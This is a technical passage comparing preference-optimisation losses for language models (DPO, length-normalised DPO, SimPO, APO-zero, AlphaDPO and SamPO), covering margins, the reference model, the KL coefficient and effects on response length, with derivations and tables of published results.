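Some developers have chosen APO-zero after their own comparisons. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025), the announcement of a 3-billion-parameter model, describes a preference stage with APO and reports higher benchmark performance in internal tests, but gives no figures. *The Smol Training Playbook*, Hugging Face's later guide to how it built the model, reports that APO-zero raised the IFEval score by 15 to 20 percentage points over supervised fine-tuning and had the best overall results on benchmarks outside the training task. This is not a gain over DPO, and the training data for the comparison targeted the kind of instructions that IFEval tests.

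The preference data for SmolLM3's reasoning mode resembled Stronger Preferred, except that the rejected answers came from a small outside model instead of SmolLM3. APO-zero can therefore accompany large gains even when the preference pairs are not minimal revisions.

Neither account describes dividing rewards by token count, though SmolLM3's reasoning answers were often very long and the training data for this stage allowed up to 24,000 tokens. With summed rewards and $\beta = 0.1$, the value Hugging Face preferred, an average log-ratio of just 0.004 per token gives a 10,000-token answer a reward of 4, where APO-zero's slope is about 7% of its maximum. Averaging over tokens would delay this decline on such answers, but whether that would improve the model is unknown.

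No published ablation compares APO-zero on averaged rewards with the original version, or LFM2's joint loss with LN-DPO alone. In the closest comparison, Gorbatovski and colleagues tested a relative and an absolute loss on the same length-normalised score. The score came from AlphaPO, a variant of SimPO that applies a nonlinear function to the average log-likelihood per token. With Qwen2.5-14B, the relative loss averaged 31.6% on the mathematics tests and the absolute loss averaged 29.2%. With the 7B model, the averages were 29.5% and 29.2%.

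This comparison is only weak evidence against a length-normalised APO-zero. AlphaPO's score uses no reference model and, at the settings used, cannot exceed zero, so the absolute loss pushes the chosen score towards a limit at which every token has probability 1. By contrast, the rewards in LFM2's absolute term can move above or below zero.

The ablation by Im and colleagues is closer to LFM2's joint loss. When they removed their penalty on changes in a pair's total probability, leaving only length-normalised DPO, performance on AlpacaEval fell. This suggests that controlling the level of the rewards can help even when they are averaged over tokens. But the penalty still allows the chosen response to become less probable if the rejected one becomes more probable, whereas APO-zero discourages both changes.

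## The margin and the reference model: from length-normalised DPO to SimPO

SimPO adds no absolute term to LN-DPO's loss. It removes the reference model instead, and subtracts a constant margin $\gamma$ from the reward difference. Let $a_\theta(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the policy's average log-probability per token, and $a_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ the same average under the reference model. In this notation, the loss that Meng and colleagues propose is

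$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[a_\theta(y_w) - a_\theta(y_l)\big] - \gamma\Big)\Big]$$

For LN-DPO with a margin $m$, the expression inside the sigmoid is instead

$$\beta\big[a_\theta(y_w) - a_\theta(y_l)\big] - \beta\big[a_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w) - a_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)\big] - m$$

Apart from the name of the margin, the two expressions differ only in the reference gap, $a_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w) - a_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)$. SimPO is therefore LN-DPO with a reference model whose gap is always zero. In LN-DPO, the gap makes the effective margin vary from pair to pair.

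### A reference model with no preferences

Suppose the reference model gives each of the $V$ tokens in its vocabulary probability $1/V$ at every step. A response $y$ then has reference log-probability $-|y|\log V$, which averages to $-\log V$ per token whatever its length. The reference gap is zero for every pair, so LN-DPO with this reference and a margin is exactly SimPO.

Without averaging, the lengths do not cancel, and the same reference adds $\beta\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)\log V$ to DPO's reward difference. With $V = 128{,}000$, $\beta = 0.1$, a 400-token chosen response and a 100-token rejected one, this term is about 353. If the policy's average log-probability is −1 per token, the policy contributes −30. The total reward difference is then about 323, so the loss on this pair is practically zero before training starts. If the labels are swapped, the loss is about 323.

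Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaDPO*, state a similar equivalence as a theorem, but they identify $\gamma$ with the uniform reference's gap, $\beta\log U(y_w \mid x) - \beta\log U(y_l \mid x)$, and call it a constant. By their definition of $U$, this gap depends on the lengths of the two responses. Dividing each log-probability by its response's token count makes the gap zero for every pair. The uniform reference therefore does not explain SimPO's margin, which is a separate addition.

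### A margin for each pair

Matching the two expressions when $m = 0$ gives the margin that turns SimPO into LN-DPO:

$$\gamma_{w,l} = \beta\left[\frac{1}{|y_w|}\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)\right]$$

Ahrabian and colleagues point out this connection, but their printed formula omits $\beta$ and puts the division by length inside the logarithm. With $\beta = 3$, the omission makes the margin a third of its correct size.

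The table applies both losses to the earlier pair, whose average log-ratios are 0.05 for the chosen response and 0.10 for the rejected one. It assumes one case in which the reference model gives the chosen response a higher probability per token than the rejected one, and another in which it gives the chosen response a lower probability per token.

| | Reference favours chosen | Reference favours rejected |
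|---|---|---|
| Reference average (chosen, rejected) | −1.00, −1.20 | −1.20, −1.00 |
| Policy average (chosen, rejected) | −0.95, −1.10 | −1.15, −0.90 |
| LN-DPO's implied margin, β = 5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| LN-DPO, value inside the sigmoid | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| LN-DPO, gradient weight | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| SimPO, value inside the sigmoid (β = 2, γ = 1) | −0.70 | −1.50 |
| SimPO, gradient weight | 0.67 | 0.82 |

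LN-DPO treats the two cases alike because its loss depends only on the change since the start of training. SimPO's loss depends on the policy's current probabilities, so its gradient is larger when the rejected response is still the more probable one per token.

Ahrabian and colleagues argue that LN-DPO's margin shifts weight towards easy pairs, which the reference model already separates, and may make the loss less prone to overfitting and less sensitive to wrong labels. This is true relative to SimPO, which would give these two cases weights of 0.65 and 0.80 at the start of training, while LN-DPO gives every pair 0.5. When the reference model disagrees with the label, SimPO's extra weight does harm if the label is wrong, but if it is right, the model has the most to learn from these pairs.

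Wu and colleagues doubt that the reference gap carries much information about preferences. They plotted the difference between the reference model's log-probabilities for chosen and rejected responses during training, and it fluctuated with no clear pattern. But they used summed log-probabilities, so differences in length may account for some of the fluctuation.

### What a margin does in a logistic loss

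Meng and colleagues introduce the margin to ensure that the chosen response's reward exceeds the rejected one's by at least $\gamma$, but a logistic loss can't ensure this. The weight on a pair's gradient is $\sigma(\gamma - \Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the reward difference. This weight falls smoothly as $\Delta$ grows and is still one half at $\Delta = \gamma$.

| Reward difference Δ | Weight with γ = 0 | Weight with γ = 1 | Ratio |
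|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.953 | 0.982 | 1.03 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.731 | 1.46 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.500 | 1.86 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.119 | 2.51 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.018 | 2.69 |

SimPO keeps pushing the gap in log-likelihood wider after it reaches $\gamma/\beta$, whereas a hinge loss would stop at that margin. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) describes SimPO's push as lasting until the gap reaches $\gamma/\beta$. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* more accurately calls its own margins "soft penalties, not hard constraints".

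As the last column shows, the margin barely changes the weight on pairs in the wrong order, which is already close to 1, but it multiplies the weight on well-ordered pairs by up to $e^\gamma$, about 2.7 here. Training with a margin therefore puts more weight on widening gaps that already have the right sign.

The margin also changes what the reward difference means. Suppose judges prefer one response to another 75% of the time, and the dataset contains both labels in that proportion. Without a margin, the loss is lowest at $\Delta = \log 3 \approx 1.10$, which corresponds to a 75% preference under the Bradley–Terry model. With $\gamma = 1$, the minimum moves to about 1.78, which would correspond to 86%. The margin therefore exaggerates the preference, although the minimum stays at zero when the labels are evenly split.

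Margins predate SimPO. According to Lambert, the loss for Llama 2's reward model subtracted a margin that depended on how strongly annotators preferred the chosen response. The developers dropped the margin for Llama 3 because it helped less as they scaled up.

### The margin per token

Since $\gamma$ applies after multiplication by $\beta$, margins are easier to compare as $\gamma/\beta$. This is the gap in average log-probability per token at which the weight is one half. Its exponential is the ratio between the two responses' geometric-mean token probabilities at that gap. The table gives the settings from Meng and colleagues' experiments and, in the last row, the joint example from the *LFM2 Technical Report*.

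| Setting | β | Margin | Margin / β | Probability ratio per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO, Mistral base | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 2.23 |
| SimPO, Mistral instruct | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 1.13 |
| SimPO, Llama 3 base | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.65 |
| SimPO, Llama 3 instruct | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.56 | 1.75 |
| SimPO, Llama 3 instruct, second version | 10 | 3.0 | 0.30 | 1.35 |
| LFM2, joint example | 5 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 1.02 |

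The second version for Llama 3 has the largest $\gamma$ but a smaller per-token margin than the first. LFM2's margin is 0.02, against 0.50 for SimPO on Llama 3 base, but the two aren't directly comparable. SimPO's margin applies to the total gap, including any that existed before training, so a pair that starts with a gap of 0.6 has already passed it. LFM2 keeps the reference model, so training has to widen every pair's original gap by 0.02.

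### The margin sweep and the γ = 0 ablation

Meng and colleagues trained models with SimPO using a range of margins $\gamma$ and measured reward accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher reward. Accuracy kept rising with $\gamma$, but the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose and then fell, so a larger margin can improve a model's ranking of given responses while making the responses it writes worse.

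Larger margins also spread out the reward differences and lowered the average log-likelihood of the chosen responses. Meng and colleagues suspect a trade-off between approximating the true rewards and keeping the likelihoods well calibrated, but they leave the question to later work. The drop in likelihood may be partly because an average log-probability cannot exceed zero. For a per-token gap of 0.8, the rejected response's average must be −0.8 or lower, even if the model assigns probability 1 to every token of the chosen response. A large margin can therefore be met only by making rejected responses improbable. Because the same parameters determine both probabilities and the two responses often share wording, the chosen responses may become less probable too.

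They also tested $\gamma = 0$ in two settings. The base setting starts from a Mistral 7B model fine-tuned on UltraChat and uses UltraFeedback pairs. The instruct setting starts from Mistral 7B Instruct and uses pairs of that model's own responses.

| Benchmark (win rate, %) | Base, γ = 1.6 | Base, γ = 0 | Instruct, γ = 0.3 | Instruct, γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 21.5 | 16.8 | 32.1 | 30.9 |
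| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 20.8 | 14.3 | 34.8 | 34.2 |
| Arena-Hard | 16.6 | 11.7 | 21.0 | 20.5 |

Removing the margin lowered win rates by about five to six points in the base setting and about one point or less in the instruct setting. The instruct drop is smaller than the raw win rate's standard deviation of about 1.4 points, and the tuned margin was much smaller in that setting, so removing it changed less. If $\beta$ and the learning rate stayed at the values chosen for the full method, the ablation overstates how much win rates would fall after retuning. Removing length normalisation lowered win rates more in both settings.

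Adding a margin to ordinary DPO did not help. The length-controlled win rate rose from 15.1% to 15.2% in the base setting and fell from 26.8% to 23.0% in the instruct setting. Meng and colleagues explain that DPO already has a margin for each pair, because its reference model contributes $\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x) - \beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$. This fits the small drops in performance that Zhao and colleagues measured when they added margins to DPO and LN-DPO. The evidence for a constant margin therefore comes mostly from losses without a reference model, and gives little support for the constant margin in LFM2's joint example.

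### Between a fixed margin and a reference model

Zhao and colleagues conclude that SimPO's margin acts as a substitute for a reference policy. They imagine a policy $\pi_\gamma$ that gives every chosen response a higher average log-probability than its rejected partner, by the same amount for each pair. Using $\pi_\gamma$ as the reference in LN-DPO gives SimPO. This requires a per-token probability ratio of $\exp(\gamma/\beta)$, not the $\exp(\gamma)$ printed in the paper. Such a policy would already rank every training pair correctly, so it helps interpret the formula but isn't a model that a developer could load.

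This reading led them to blend $\pi_\gamma$ with the real reference model. With mixing weight $c$ between 0 and 1, the value inside the sigmoid is

$$\beta\big[a_\theta(y_w) - a_\theta(y_l)\big] - c\,\beta\big[a_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w) - a_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)\big] - (1-c)\,\gamma$$

Setting $c = 0$ gives SimPO and $c = 1$ gives LN-DPO. Some intermediate values did better than either. Adding the mixture to LN-DPO raised the length-controlled win rate from 44.3% to 47.5% with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, but only from 61.4% to 61.9% with Llama 3 70B. Removing the mixture from the complete RainbowPO method lowered the GPT-4 Turbo score by 1.1 points and raised the Llama 3 70B score by 0.7, so the benefit is uncertain once the other components are in place.

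AlphaDPO, the method of Wu and colleagues, also varies the margin by pair, but in the opposite direction. Its margin is

$$\gamma + \alpha M^*, \qquad M = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

where $M$ is DPO's summed reward difference and $M^*$ is $M$ minus its mean over the training data, divided by its standard deviation. With $\gamma = 0.4$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, a pair whose $M$ is one standard deviation above the mean has a margin of 0.6, and one equally far below has 0.2. The margin grows as training separates a pair, which keeps up the weight on pairs that the model is learning well. The reference gap enters $M$ with a minus sign, so AlphaDPO demands less when the reference model already favours the chosen response, while LN-DPO demands more. And because $M$ is a sum over tokens,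 pairs of long responses tend to get the most extreme margins, even though the rewards themselves are averages.

Wu and colleagues write that $\alpha = 0$ gives SimPO and $\alpha = 1$ corresponds to DPO. The first claim is right. With $\alpha = 1$ and no standardisation or averaging, however, the loss is not DPO, because the policy's log-probabilities cancel inside the sigmoid and only the reference gap and $\gamma$ remain.

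Their ablation compares several margins on AlpacaEval 2:

| Added to the constant γ | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Mistral 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (SimPO) | 55.6 | 30.2 |
| Policy and reference (AlphaDPO) | 58.7 | 32.3 |
| Policy only | 57.2 | 31.6 |
| Reference gap, same sign as LN-DPO | 56.3 | 28.6 |
| Reference gap, opposite sign | 56.3 | 32.2 |

The scores are length-controlled win rates in percent. On Llama, the sign of the reference gap made no difference, and on Mistral, using LN-DPO's sign did worse than using no reference model. This is evidence that the reference model's ranking is not a useful target in itself, though most of the differences are only one or two points, and AlphaDPO had an extra coefficient to tune. AlphaDPO without its constant $\gamma$ scored 51.2% on Llama, so the varying part of the margin did not replace the fixed part.

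AlphaDPO must also treat its margin as a constant when computing the gradient. Otherwise the model can lower the loss by shrinking $M$, which works against the preference. When the margin was not held constant, the win rate on Llama fell to 2.7%.

*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) raises the margin for pairs with a clear reward gap, assuming that pairs with a small gap are more ambiguous. The paper relates this to label smoothing, which trains a classifier on softened labels instead of hard ones.

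Li, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model*, compute the margin from the policy alone. Their method, LMPO, uses

$$m = (1 - p_w)\big(1 - (p_w - p_l)^5\big), \qquad p_y = \exp\left(a_\theta(y)\,\frac{|y_w| + |y_l|}{2|y|}\right)$$

LMPO then standardises the margin $m$ much as AlphaDPO does and multiplies it by a coefficient $\lambda$. The fifth power is usually close to zero, so the margin is roughly $1 - p_w$ and is large when the chosen response is improbable. The length factor inflates $p$ for the longer response, so LMPO sets a larger margin for pairs in which the shorter response was chosen. For example, if two responses of 400 and 100 tokens both average −0.5 per token, the margin before standardisation is 0.26 when the longer one is chosen and 0.73 when the shorter one is.

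On the Mistral base model, raising $\lambda$ from 0.05 to 1.0 shortened the average response from 1,751 to 1,351 characters. The length-controlled win rate rose from 16.1% to 20.9%, while the raw win rate barely changed, from 14.6% to 14.9%. The margin was also meant to keep the chosen responses from losing probability, but their log-probabilities fell faster with the larger $\lambda$, which Li and colleagues call undesirable.

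LMPO's length-controlled win rate was 3.2 points above SimPO's on this model and within 0.3 points of it on the other three. That 3.2-point gap, the only clear lead, is over Li and colleagues' own run of SimPO, which scored 17.7%, whereas Meng and colleagues reported 21.5%. LMPO is more useful for shortening responses than as a general improvement on the constant margin.

### What the reference model costs and what it protects

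In Meng and colleagues' test on Llama 3 8B with eight H100 GPUs, SimPO cut run time by about 20% and peak memory per GPU by about 10% compared with a standard implementation of DPO. They note that DPO can match SimPO's memory use by running the reference model separately from training. Computing the reference log-probabilities in advance and reusing them over several epochs or runs also recovers much of the time. The savings are therefore a weak reason to choose SimPO.

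The downside of dropping the reference model is less obvious, because the reference model affects only the weight of the update on a pair, not its direction. In LN-DPO, this weight shrinks as the pair moves from its starting point in the intended direction.

Suppose the rejected response starts with the higher average log-probability, by 0.5 per token. With $\gamma/\beta = 0.5$, SimPO's weight falls to one half only after the gap has shifted by 1.0 per token. If that shift came entirely from a rejected response of 200 tokens, its log-probability would have to fall by 200. Without a margin, LN-DPO's weight starts at one half and falls as soon as the gap starts to shift towards the chosen response. This limits how far the loss pushes pairs that the starting model ranked opposite to the label, but both responses can still become less probable together.

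*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) describes a trade-off between a fixed reference, which anchors the policy but may match it poorly, and a margin alone, which gives the policy more freedom but also gives the rewards more room to drift. Meng and colleagues found that models trained with SimPO stayed reasonably close to the starting model, which they attribute to a small learning rate, varied data and the robustness of large models. They concede that without explicit regularisation, a model could in principle reach a low SimPO loss while its text degenerates.

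Ahrabian and colleagues measured the drift on Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium after a broad search over settings. In each method's best run, the KL divergence from the fine-tuned model was 20.7% lower for SimPO than for DPO, and 26.0% lower for LN-DPO. These figures are summed over tokens, so they partly reflect response length, which was 22.9% shorter than DPO's for SimPO and 15.9% shorter for LN-DPO. Dividing KL divergence by length suggests that drift per token was about 3% higher for SimPO than for DPO, and about 12% lower for LN-DPO. The average score from the gold reward model was 2.7% higher for SimPO than for DPO, and 0.3% higher for LN-DPO. Ahrabian and colleagues still recommend LN-DPO where drift from the starting model could damage other abilities, though they did not test those abilities.

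## The KL coefficient when rewards are averaged per token

DPO's KL coefficient $\beta$ is usually close to 0.1, while length-normalised losses mostly use values from 2 to 10 because they multiply $\beta$ by a per-token average instead of a sum. If training has raised the log-probability of each of a response's 200 tokens by 0.05, the summed log-ratio is 10 and the average is 0.05. With $\beta = 0.1$, the summed reward is 1, which is enough to change the sigmoid in the loss noticeably, but the averaged reward is only 0.005. Raising the averaged reward to 1 would require $\beta = 20$.

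### Converting between the two scales

Suppose both responses in a pair have $L$ tokens, and let $S_w$ and $S_l$ be their summed log-ratios. The reward difference in LN-DPO is then

$$\beta\left(\frac{S_w}{L} - \frac{S_l}{L}\right) = \frac{\beta}{L}\,\big(S_w - S_l\big)$$

On this pair, LN-DPO with coefficient $\beta$ has the same loss and gradient as DPO with coefficient $\beta/L$. The table gives the equivalent DPO coefficient for three common LN-DPO settings.

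| Tokens in each response | LN-DPO, β = 2 | LN-DPO, β = 5 | LN-DPO, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 500 | 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 2,000 | 0.001 | 0.0025 | 0.005 |

When rewards are averaged per token, a single value of $\beta$ restrains long responses less than short ones. The sigmoid weight on a pair falls from 0.5 to 0.1 as the reward difference grows from 0 to about 2.2. With $\beta = 5$, that difference corresponds to a gap of 0.44 in the average log-ratio, whatever the length. The gap in total log-ratio is then 22 for 50-token responses and 220 for 500-token responses. DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ reaches the same weight at a total gap of 22 for either length.

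This looser restraint matters most when a developer reuses a setting on much longer data. The LFM2 developers limited the context to 1,024 tokens, so for pairs of equal length their $\beta = 5$ corresponds to a DPO coefficient of at least about 0.005. On reasoning answers of 10,000 tokens, it would correspond to 0.0005.

If the two responses differ in length, no single DPO coefficient is equivalent to the LN-DPO coefficient. In the earlier pair with 400 chosen and 100 rejected tokens, LN-DPO with $\beta = 5$ multiplies the chosen response's summed log-ratio by 0.0125 and the rejected one's by 0.05. The summed log-ratios are 20 and 10, so the reward difference is −0.25. DPO could produce this value only with $\beta = -0.025$, and a negative coefficient would train the model to prefer the rejected response. Since most pairs have unequal lengths, the conversion is only a guide to the scale of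 $\beta$.

### Published settings

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, compared preference datasets by training eight models with LN-DPO. They used $\beta = 5$ for seven models and $\beta = 0.5$ for the smallest, OLMo 2 1B. For Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, they reused the settings of Tulu 3, a family of open models built on Llama 3.1. LN-DPO is length-normalised and standard DPO is not, although they describe DPO's objective as inherently length-normalised.

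The table sets these values beside others. The first four rows are for summed rewards and the rest are for averages per token.

| Source | Loss | β |
|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | DPO | 0.1, or 0.5 for summaries |
| Meng and colleagues | DPO | 0.01 to 0.1 (range searched) |
| D'Oosterlinck and colleagues | DPO and APO | 0.1 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues, chat and summaries | DPO | 0.003 to 0.05 (best settings) |
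| Grinsztajn and colleagues | LN-DPO | 3 |
| *LFM2 Technical Report* | Length-normalised family | 5 |
| Djuhera and colleagues, two models with Tulu 3 settings | LN-DPO | 5 |
| Djuhera and colleagues, five other models | LN-DPO | 5 |
| Djuhera and colleagues, OLMo 2 1B | LN-DPO | 0.5 |
| Meng and colleagues | SimPO | 2 to 2.5, or 10 in one setting |

Two experiments that used both summed and averaged rewards fit the conversion. With averaging, $\beta$ was 30 times as large for Grinsztajn and colleagues' Reddit summaries (3 against 0.1) and 400 times as large for Huang and colleagues' chat responses (2.0 against 0.005).

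Both ratios are close to typical response lengths for these tasks. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, which introduced the token-sampling method SamPO, reports that Reddit summaries from models trained with various losses averaged 32 to 70 tokens and that Llama 3 8B Instruct's answers on AlpacaEval 2 averaged 421. These are lengths of generated text, so they only approximate the lengths of the training responses.

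For chat responses of 200 to 400 tokens, DPO's usual coefficient of 0.1 corresponds to 20 to 40 when rewards are averaged per token, but the usual settings for averaged rewards are lower. A setting of 5 corresponds to a DPO coefficient between 0.0125 and 0.025, which is within the range that Gorbatovski and colleagues found best for DPO. Comparing DPO at 0.1 with LN-DPO at 5 on such data therefore changes both the strength of the KL restraint and the treatment of length. If LN-DPO does better, DPO may be able to achieve part of the gain with a smaller coefficient.

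### What β still controls

In DPO's derivation, $\beta$ weights the KL divergence from the reference model. When the loss averages over tokens, the derivation by Grinsztajn and colleagues shows that $\beta$ instead weights the divergence between length-normalised versions of the policy and the reference model. The *LFM2 Technical Report* calls its value of $\beta$ the "standard KL coefficient", but with averaging, the same number no longer sets the same trade-off between reward and the policy's total divergence.

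SimPO has no reference model, which is equivalent to having a uniform one. Its $\beta$ therefore penalises moving away from random text and does nothing to keep the policy close to the model the developer started with.

In all three losses, $\beta$ still sets the steepness of the sigmoid, so a larger $\beta$ makes a pair's weight fall sooner as the gap between its responses grows. Suppose the average log-probability per token is 1 higher for the chosen response than for the rejected one, which makes its geometric-mean token probability about 2.7 times as high. Under SimPO without a margin, this pair has a weight of 0.08 with $\beta = 2.5$ and 0.48 with $\beta = 0.1$. With the smaller $\beta$, training still pushes the two responses apart almost as hard as at a gap of zero, where the weight is 0.5.

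$\beta$ also multiplies the gradient in all three losses. With plain gradient descent, a tenfold increase in $\beta$ makes the first step ten times as large if the sigmoid weight stays the same, just as a tenfold increase in the learning rate would. Most developers use Adam or AdamW, which both divide each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its size, so a constant factor largely cancels. The learning rate then sets the step size, and $\beta$ acts mainly through the sigmoid.

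The factor does not cancel if the loss also contains a term without $\beta$, such as a supervised loss on the chosen response. Raising $\beta$ then gives the preference term more relative weight early in training. This doesn't happen in LFM2's joint example, because $\beta$ multiplies the rewards in both the relative and the absolute term.

These two effects explain why people describe a larger $\beta$ in opposite ways. It increases the gradient while a pair's gap is small but makes the gradient fade sooner as the gap grows. The SamPO developers write that a larger $\beta$ generally encourages the policy to explore a larger optimisation space. In their own experiment on Llama 3 8B Instruct, however, the models trained with larger values stayed closer to the starting model in both response length and length-controlled win rate:

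| β in SamPO | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.9 | 22.6 | 421 |
| 0.01 | 33.1 | 24.8 | 317 |
| 0.05 | 30.0 | 27.6 | 396 |
| 0.1 | 29.1 | 27.9 | 420 |
| 0.3 | 28.5 | 28.2 | 422 |
| 0.5 | 26.7 | 26.7 | 424 |

They trained each model for one epoch with AdamW, which should have largely cancelled the effect of $\beta$ on step size. The length-controlled win rate was highest at $\beta = 0.01$ and the raw win rate at $\beta = 0.3$. The models' average score on five other benchmarks, which test knowledge, mathematics and instruction following, varied by less than one point across values of $\beta$.

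### SimPO's β sweep

Meng and colleagues varied $\beta$ for both DPO and SimPO on the fine-tuned Mistral 7B base model. For both losses, the KL divergence from the reference model fell as $\beta$ rose, and at high values of $\beta$ it fell more sharply for DPO. SimPO's loss doesn't penalise this divergence, so the steeper sigmoid probably caused SimPO's decrease. If they kept $\gamma$ fixed, raising $\beta$ also lowered the margin per token, which would also have reduced the divergence.

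They measured the divergence on held-out chosen responses, so the model may have moved by a different amount on text that it generates itself.

A smaller $\beta$ sometimes gave a higher length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, even though the trained model diverged further from the reference model. Meng and colleagues suggest that staying close to a weak reference model may not help. The model in this test had a win rate of only 8.4% before preference training.

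For Llama 3 8B Instruct, which started with a 26.0% win rate, Meng and colleagues report that a large value such as $\beta = 10$ worked better. This fits their explanation, but the published scores don't isolate the effect of $\beta$. SimPO's win rate rose from 44.7% in the first version of the experiment ($\beta = 2.5$) to 53.7% in the second ($\beta = 10$). The second version also used a different margin and training data relabelled with a stronger reward model. DPO's score rose from 40.3% to 48.2% on the relabelled data, so the better labels probably account for most of SimPO's gain.

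### Collapse at small β

The SamPO paper reports that SimPO's performance collapsed under the training conditions used for the other methods, $\beta = 0.1$ for three epochs. Its SimPO results therefore use $\beta = 2.5$ and a single epoch. The paper doesn't give scores for the collapsed run or say which of the two changes prevented the collapse.

The arithmetic suggests that the small coefficient was at least partly responsible. With $\beta = 0.1$ and no margin, a pair's weight falls to 0.08 only when the gap in average log-probability reaches about 25 per token. This requires the rejected response's geometric-mean token probability to be about one in 70 billion or lower. A positive margin increases the required gap. The same coefficient is reasonable in DPO because DPO sums over tokens, so the weight reaches 0.08 at a total gap of about 25. For two 200-token responses, a gap of 25 per token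 would total 5,000.

A small coefficient doesn't always lead to collapse. Djuhera and colleagues trained OLMo 2 1B with $\beta = 0.5$ for one epoch on the dataset developed for Tulu 3, and its average over 14 benchmarks rose from 33.3% to 37.6%. Its learning rate of $2.5 \times 10^{-6}$ was the highest of their eight models, and the others used $5 \times 10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$. They kept each model's settings the same across datasets, so their results don't show whether $\beta = 5$ would have worked better.

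A larger coefficient does not guarantee a good result. In the SamPO experiments, one epoch of SimPO with $\beta = 2.5$ lowered Tulu 2 13B's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, from 40.6% to 29.6%. It also lowered the length-controlled win rate from 10.0% to 7.8%, although the IFEval score rose from 37.2% to 47.2%.

The learning rate can matter more than $\beta$ for preserving other abilities. Users reported that the released SimPO version of Llama 3 8B Instruct, trained with $\beta = 10$, had become worse at mathematics and general knowledge. Meng and colleagues then retrained the model with lower learning rates.

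| Learning rate | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | GSM8K (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before SimPO | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| 10⁻⁶ (released) | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

Even with the largest $\beta$ tested, doubling the learning rate from $5 \times 10^{-7}$ lowered the GSM8K score by about 20 points. On Gemma 2 9B, however, learning rates between $6 \times 10^{-7}$ and $10^{-6}$ made little difference to these scores. A developer who changes only $\beta$ may therefore miss that the learning rate is causing a drop in scores, and the safe range of learning rates depends on the model.

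### A separate coefficient for each pair

With a fixed $\beta$, a given gap in average log-ratio is treated the same on short and long responses. Some methods vary the coefficient instead. For example, the loss in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* in effect divides both $\beta$ and the margin by a per-prompt scale. The contextual scaling that Zhao and colleagues tested also changes the effective coefficient, but it did not clearly improve LN-DPO.

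The coefficient can also depend on length. The SamPO developers tested a loss called DPO-SANorm, which averages the log-ratios and then multiplies the reward difference by the mean length of the two responses:

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{SANorm}} = \beta\,\frac{|y_w| + |y_l|}{2}\left(\frac{S_w}{|y_w|} - \frac{S_l}{|y_l|}\right)$$

If the lengths are equal, this is exactly DPO with the same $\beta$, so long pairs regain the influence they lose under LN-DPO. If the lengths differ, the two responses still have equal total weight in the gradient, as in LN-DPO. For the pair with 400 and 100 tokens, $\beta = 0.1$ gives an effective LN-DPO coefficient of 25.

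Similarly, SamPO's expected reward difference equals that of LN-DPO with a coefficient of $\beta$ times the length of the shorter response. For the same pair and $\beta$, this coefficient is 10. The actual difference varies around the expected value because SamPO samples tokens at random.

On Tulu 2 13B, both methods used $\beta = 0.1$. DPO-SANorm had a length-controlled win rate of 14.5%, compared with 15.0% for DPO and 17.6% for SamPO. Its average over the five other benchmarks was 52.4%, compared with 52.8% for DPO and 53.0% for SamPO. The SamPO developers argue that averaging removes useful variation between tokens. But the two methods also had different effective coefficients on every pair of unequal length, and the developers report no separate tuning of $\beta$ for DPO-SANorm. They also did not test LN-DPO with a fixed coefficient, so it is unclear whether adjusting $\beta$ for each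 pair's length improves on a well-chosen constant.

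## Effects on response length

DPO tends to make models write longer answers, and developers introduced averaging over tokens partly to prevent this. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) were the first to measure the problem closely, in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on two human-labelled datasets: the Anthropic Helpful and Harmless dialogues and a collection of Reddit posts with short summaries.

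### How far DPO outgrows its training data

In both datasets the chosen responses are only slightly longer than the rejected ones.

| Length in tokens | Chosen, mean | Rejected, mean | Chosen, median | Rejected, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogues | 79.6 | 75.7 | 57 | 51 |
| Summaries | 37.9 | 35.2 | 36 | 34 |

Park and colleagues trained models with $\beta$ set to 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5 and sampled 256 answers from each. On average, the answers were about twice as long as those in the training data, and many were longer than almost anything in it. Smaller values of $\beta$ gave longer answers.

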